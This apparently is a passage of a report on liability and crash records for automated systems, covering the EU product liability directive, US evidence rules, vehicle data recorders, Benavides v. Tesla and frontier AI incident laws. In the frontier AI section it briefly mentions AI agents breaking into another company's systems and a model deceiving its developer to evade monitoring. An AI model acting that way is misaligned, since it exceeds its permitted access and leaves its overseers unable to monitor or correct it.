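Evidence about other products of the same kind can sometimes replace a missing log. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the same court let national judges infer a defect and its effects from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. A patient without the pump's log might similarly rely on tests showing that many pumps of that model stopped late.

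EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Products placed on the market before the deadline generally stay under the old rules, which have no equivalent duty to disclose.

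Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for expected litigation, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and they can't be replaced. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deleted logs before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit usually faces no penalty under this rule.

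### Vehicle recorders and the half-second in San Francisco

In the Cruise crash, the robotaxi's brake command came 0.53 seconds too late to avoid the pedestrian. Cruise's own detailed logs made that calculation possible. The records the law requires would often not have been enough for it.

| Required record | What it stores | Time detail |
|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder, older rule | Speed, accelerator and brake use for 5 seconds before a crash | 2 samples a second |
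| US event data recorder, rule adopted in December 2024 | The same for 20 seconds | 10 samples a second |
| Data storage system in UN Regulation 157 | Activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions | Whole seconds, accurate to within 1 second |
| California's rule for autonomous vehicles | Sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision | None specified |

The US federal rule sets requirements for manufacturers that fit an *event data recorder*, the usual crash recorder in cars, but does not require them to fit one. At two samples a second, the recorder might show no braking half a second before contact and braking at contact. Braking would then have started after Cruise's deadline of 0.78 seconds before contact. If the deadline had been 0.4 seconds before contact, the same two samples could not have established whether the braking was late, but ten samples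 a second would have.

The recorder would still not show the deadline, because it does not store where the pedestrian was. It might not save a record at all. The US rule requires one if an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A 70-kilogram pedestrian would slow a two-tonne car travelling at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) by only about 1 km/h.

Regulation 157, the UN rule on automated lane-keeping, requires a separate data storage system, mainly to show whether the driver or the car was in control. Times are cut to whole seconds, so two events 0.53 seconds apart would get the same time stamp in 47 per cent of cases and appear a full second apart in the rest. The system must still preserve the order of events that share a time stamp, so an investigator could learn that an emergency manoeuvre began before a collision but not by how much. The system holds about 2,500 entries,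 meant to cover six months, and then overwrites the oldest.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules that extend beyond motorway lane-keeping to automated driving more broadly. The drafts also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Cars approved under different regulations may store different data, so an investigator has to establish which regulation applied to the car.

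California's rule is closer to what an investigator needs. It requires the car to store sensor data in a read-only form, and the manufacturer to preserve it for three years after a collision. An expert could use the data to reconstruct where people were and test how a different response would have turned out. But sensor data does not show how the software classified those people or what it predicted, and those records were the most informative parts of the Tempe log.

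In the US, NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving was active in the 30 seconds before impact. Since June 2025, the deadline for reporting the most serious has been five days. The form covers the time of the crash, the vehicle's speed beforehand and a description. Cruise's first reports of the San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, so they omitted its plainly wrong decision to move off. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and separately paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report.

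The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to require companies to collect and share safety data, and makes it an offence to withhold or falsify certain safety information. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Act leaves the data requirements to later regulations, and the government plans to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, recommended keeping data for 39 months, three months longer than the usual three-year limit for injury claims in England.

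### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how much can depend on who has the data. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he had to supervise. He bent down to look for a dropped phone while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

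Evidence at the trial showed that the car had sent Tesla a package of crash data, including video and data from its internal systems, within minutes and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs spent years trying to obtain the data, while Tesla maintained that it did not have it. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered traces from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the package on its servers. Tesla denied hiding it and called the failure a mistake.

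The plaintiffs argued that the data showed the car had detected the obstacle but neither warned McGee nor braked. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the cruise control. An ordinary crash recorder could have supported Tesla's point about the accelerator, but it could not have shown what the cameras had detected. Without the recovered package, the jury would have had much less evidence about whether the system had missed the SUV or had recognised it and failed to respond.

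In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. The company has said it will appeal.

The jury considered claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, so it did not have to decide whether Autopilot had judged wrongly or acted too late. The plaintiffs argued in part that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. If they were right, the decisive choice came before the car met any obstacle, and a record of the last few seconds alone could not have settled the case.

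### Frontier AI laws

*Frontier AI* laws apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. The report must give the incident's date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies, which would not be enough to reconstruct a decision.

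New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the general limit to 72 hours. Illinois legislators have also considered independent audits. An auditor who examined only a company's safety policies could confirm that it had a procedure for stopping a dangerous agent, but not whether a stop command had ever arrived late.

Many serious failures may fall outside these definitions too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems but apparently injured nobody, so California's rule on loss of control would not have applied. California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

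The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models requires more of the developers that sign it. They agree to report the sequence of events and, once they can, a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the inputs behind them. They also agree to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. This comes close to a decision record, but the only times required are the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, so an investigator could learn why the model's decision was wrong without learning how long an action waited in a queue.

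### When the diagnosis changes who pays

Under a *fault* rule, such as negligence, a victim has to show that a particular party failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. *Strict liability* removes the need to show a lack of care, but the victim usually still has to prove a defect or a causal link.

| Rule | Does "wrong or late" affect whether the victim gets paid? | Does it affect which company finally pays? |
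|---|---|---|
| UK insurance for self-driving cars | No | Yes, if the insurer claims against others |
| EU product liability | Usually not | Yes, through claims between companies |
| US design-defect claims | Sometimes | Yes |
| Negligence | Often | Yes |
| Contract with a promised response time | Yes | Yes |

The UK's insurance rule, from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, puts the least burden on victims. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was faulty. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer, and the companies don't have to argue about whether the model was wrong or its output was delayed in a queue until that point.

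The EU directive also gives victims little reason to distinguish a wrong decision from a late one. When courts assess a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, they must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. An emergency brake fails in its purpose whether it doesn't detect a child or detects her too late. The distinction can still become an issue if the manufacturer argues that no braking system could reasonably have responded in time.

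In many US states, the claimant in a design-defect case must propose a reasonable alternative design. A better classifier and a faster connection are different alternatives, so a claimant whose expert proposes the wrong one may lose even though the product was defective.

A negligence claim depends most on whether the decision was wrong or late when several companies are involved. Suppose the pump's log is missing, and the remaining evidence leaves a 45 per cent chance that the software supplier's carelessness caused a wrong decision, a 45 per cent chance that the network supplier's carelessness delayed the stop order, and a 10 per cent chance that neither was at fault. English and US civil courts generally require a claim to be more probable than not, so the patient would lose against both suppliers, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them was at fault. Under the EU directive,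 the pump's manufacturer is liable for a defect in either part, so the patient would not have to prove which part was defective.

The manufacturer would then have the same difficulty recovering the money from its suppliers. This seems fairer than leaving the patient with the loss, because the manufacturer could have required both suppliers to keep time-stamped records.

Stale decisions can shift responsibility to a company that did not build the system. If the purchasing agent that overspent was designed to check its limit once, and its owner corrected the limit too late, the owner was probably at fault. If the developer had promised a fresh check before every purchase, the fault was probably the developer's. Strict product liability would not help the owner recover the overspent money, because the loss is purely financial.

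The economist Steven Shavell made an influential argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for accidents, however often it uses a risky product. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes, which also gives it a reason to use the product less. For automated systems, strict liability has the practical advantage that a court need not decide how quickly a reasonable machine would have responded, which is hard when even experts disagree about how quickly a reasonable person would have.

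The law professor Ryan Abbott took the opposite position in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He argued that human drivers pay only for careless mistakes. If a machine's maker must also pay for mistakes made despite reasonable care, safer machines become more expensive than the people they could replace. He proposed applying a negligence standard to the machines and raising it as they improve. Investigators would then have to compare each response with a stated standard, and the difference between a wrong decision and a late action would matter in more cases.

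In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on fault claims involving AI, which would have set its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. National law therefore still governs fault claims, and a victim who suffers only financial loss may not be able to rely on presumptions like those in the product directive.

Neither approach guarantees good records. Under negligence law, a company may benefit from a poor log because the victim cannot prove what happened. The EU directive weakens the incentive to keep poor logs, but its disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has. If no law requires a particular time stamp, a company might decide that recording it would help claimants more than it would help the company.
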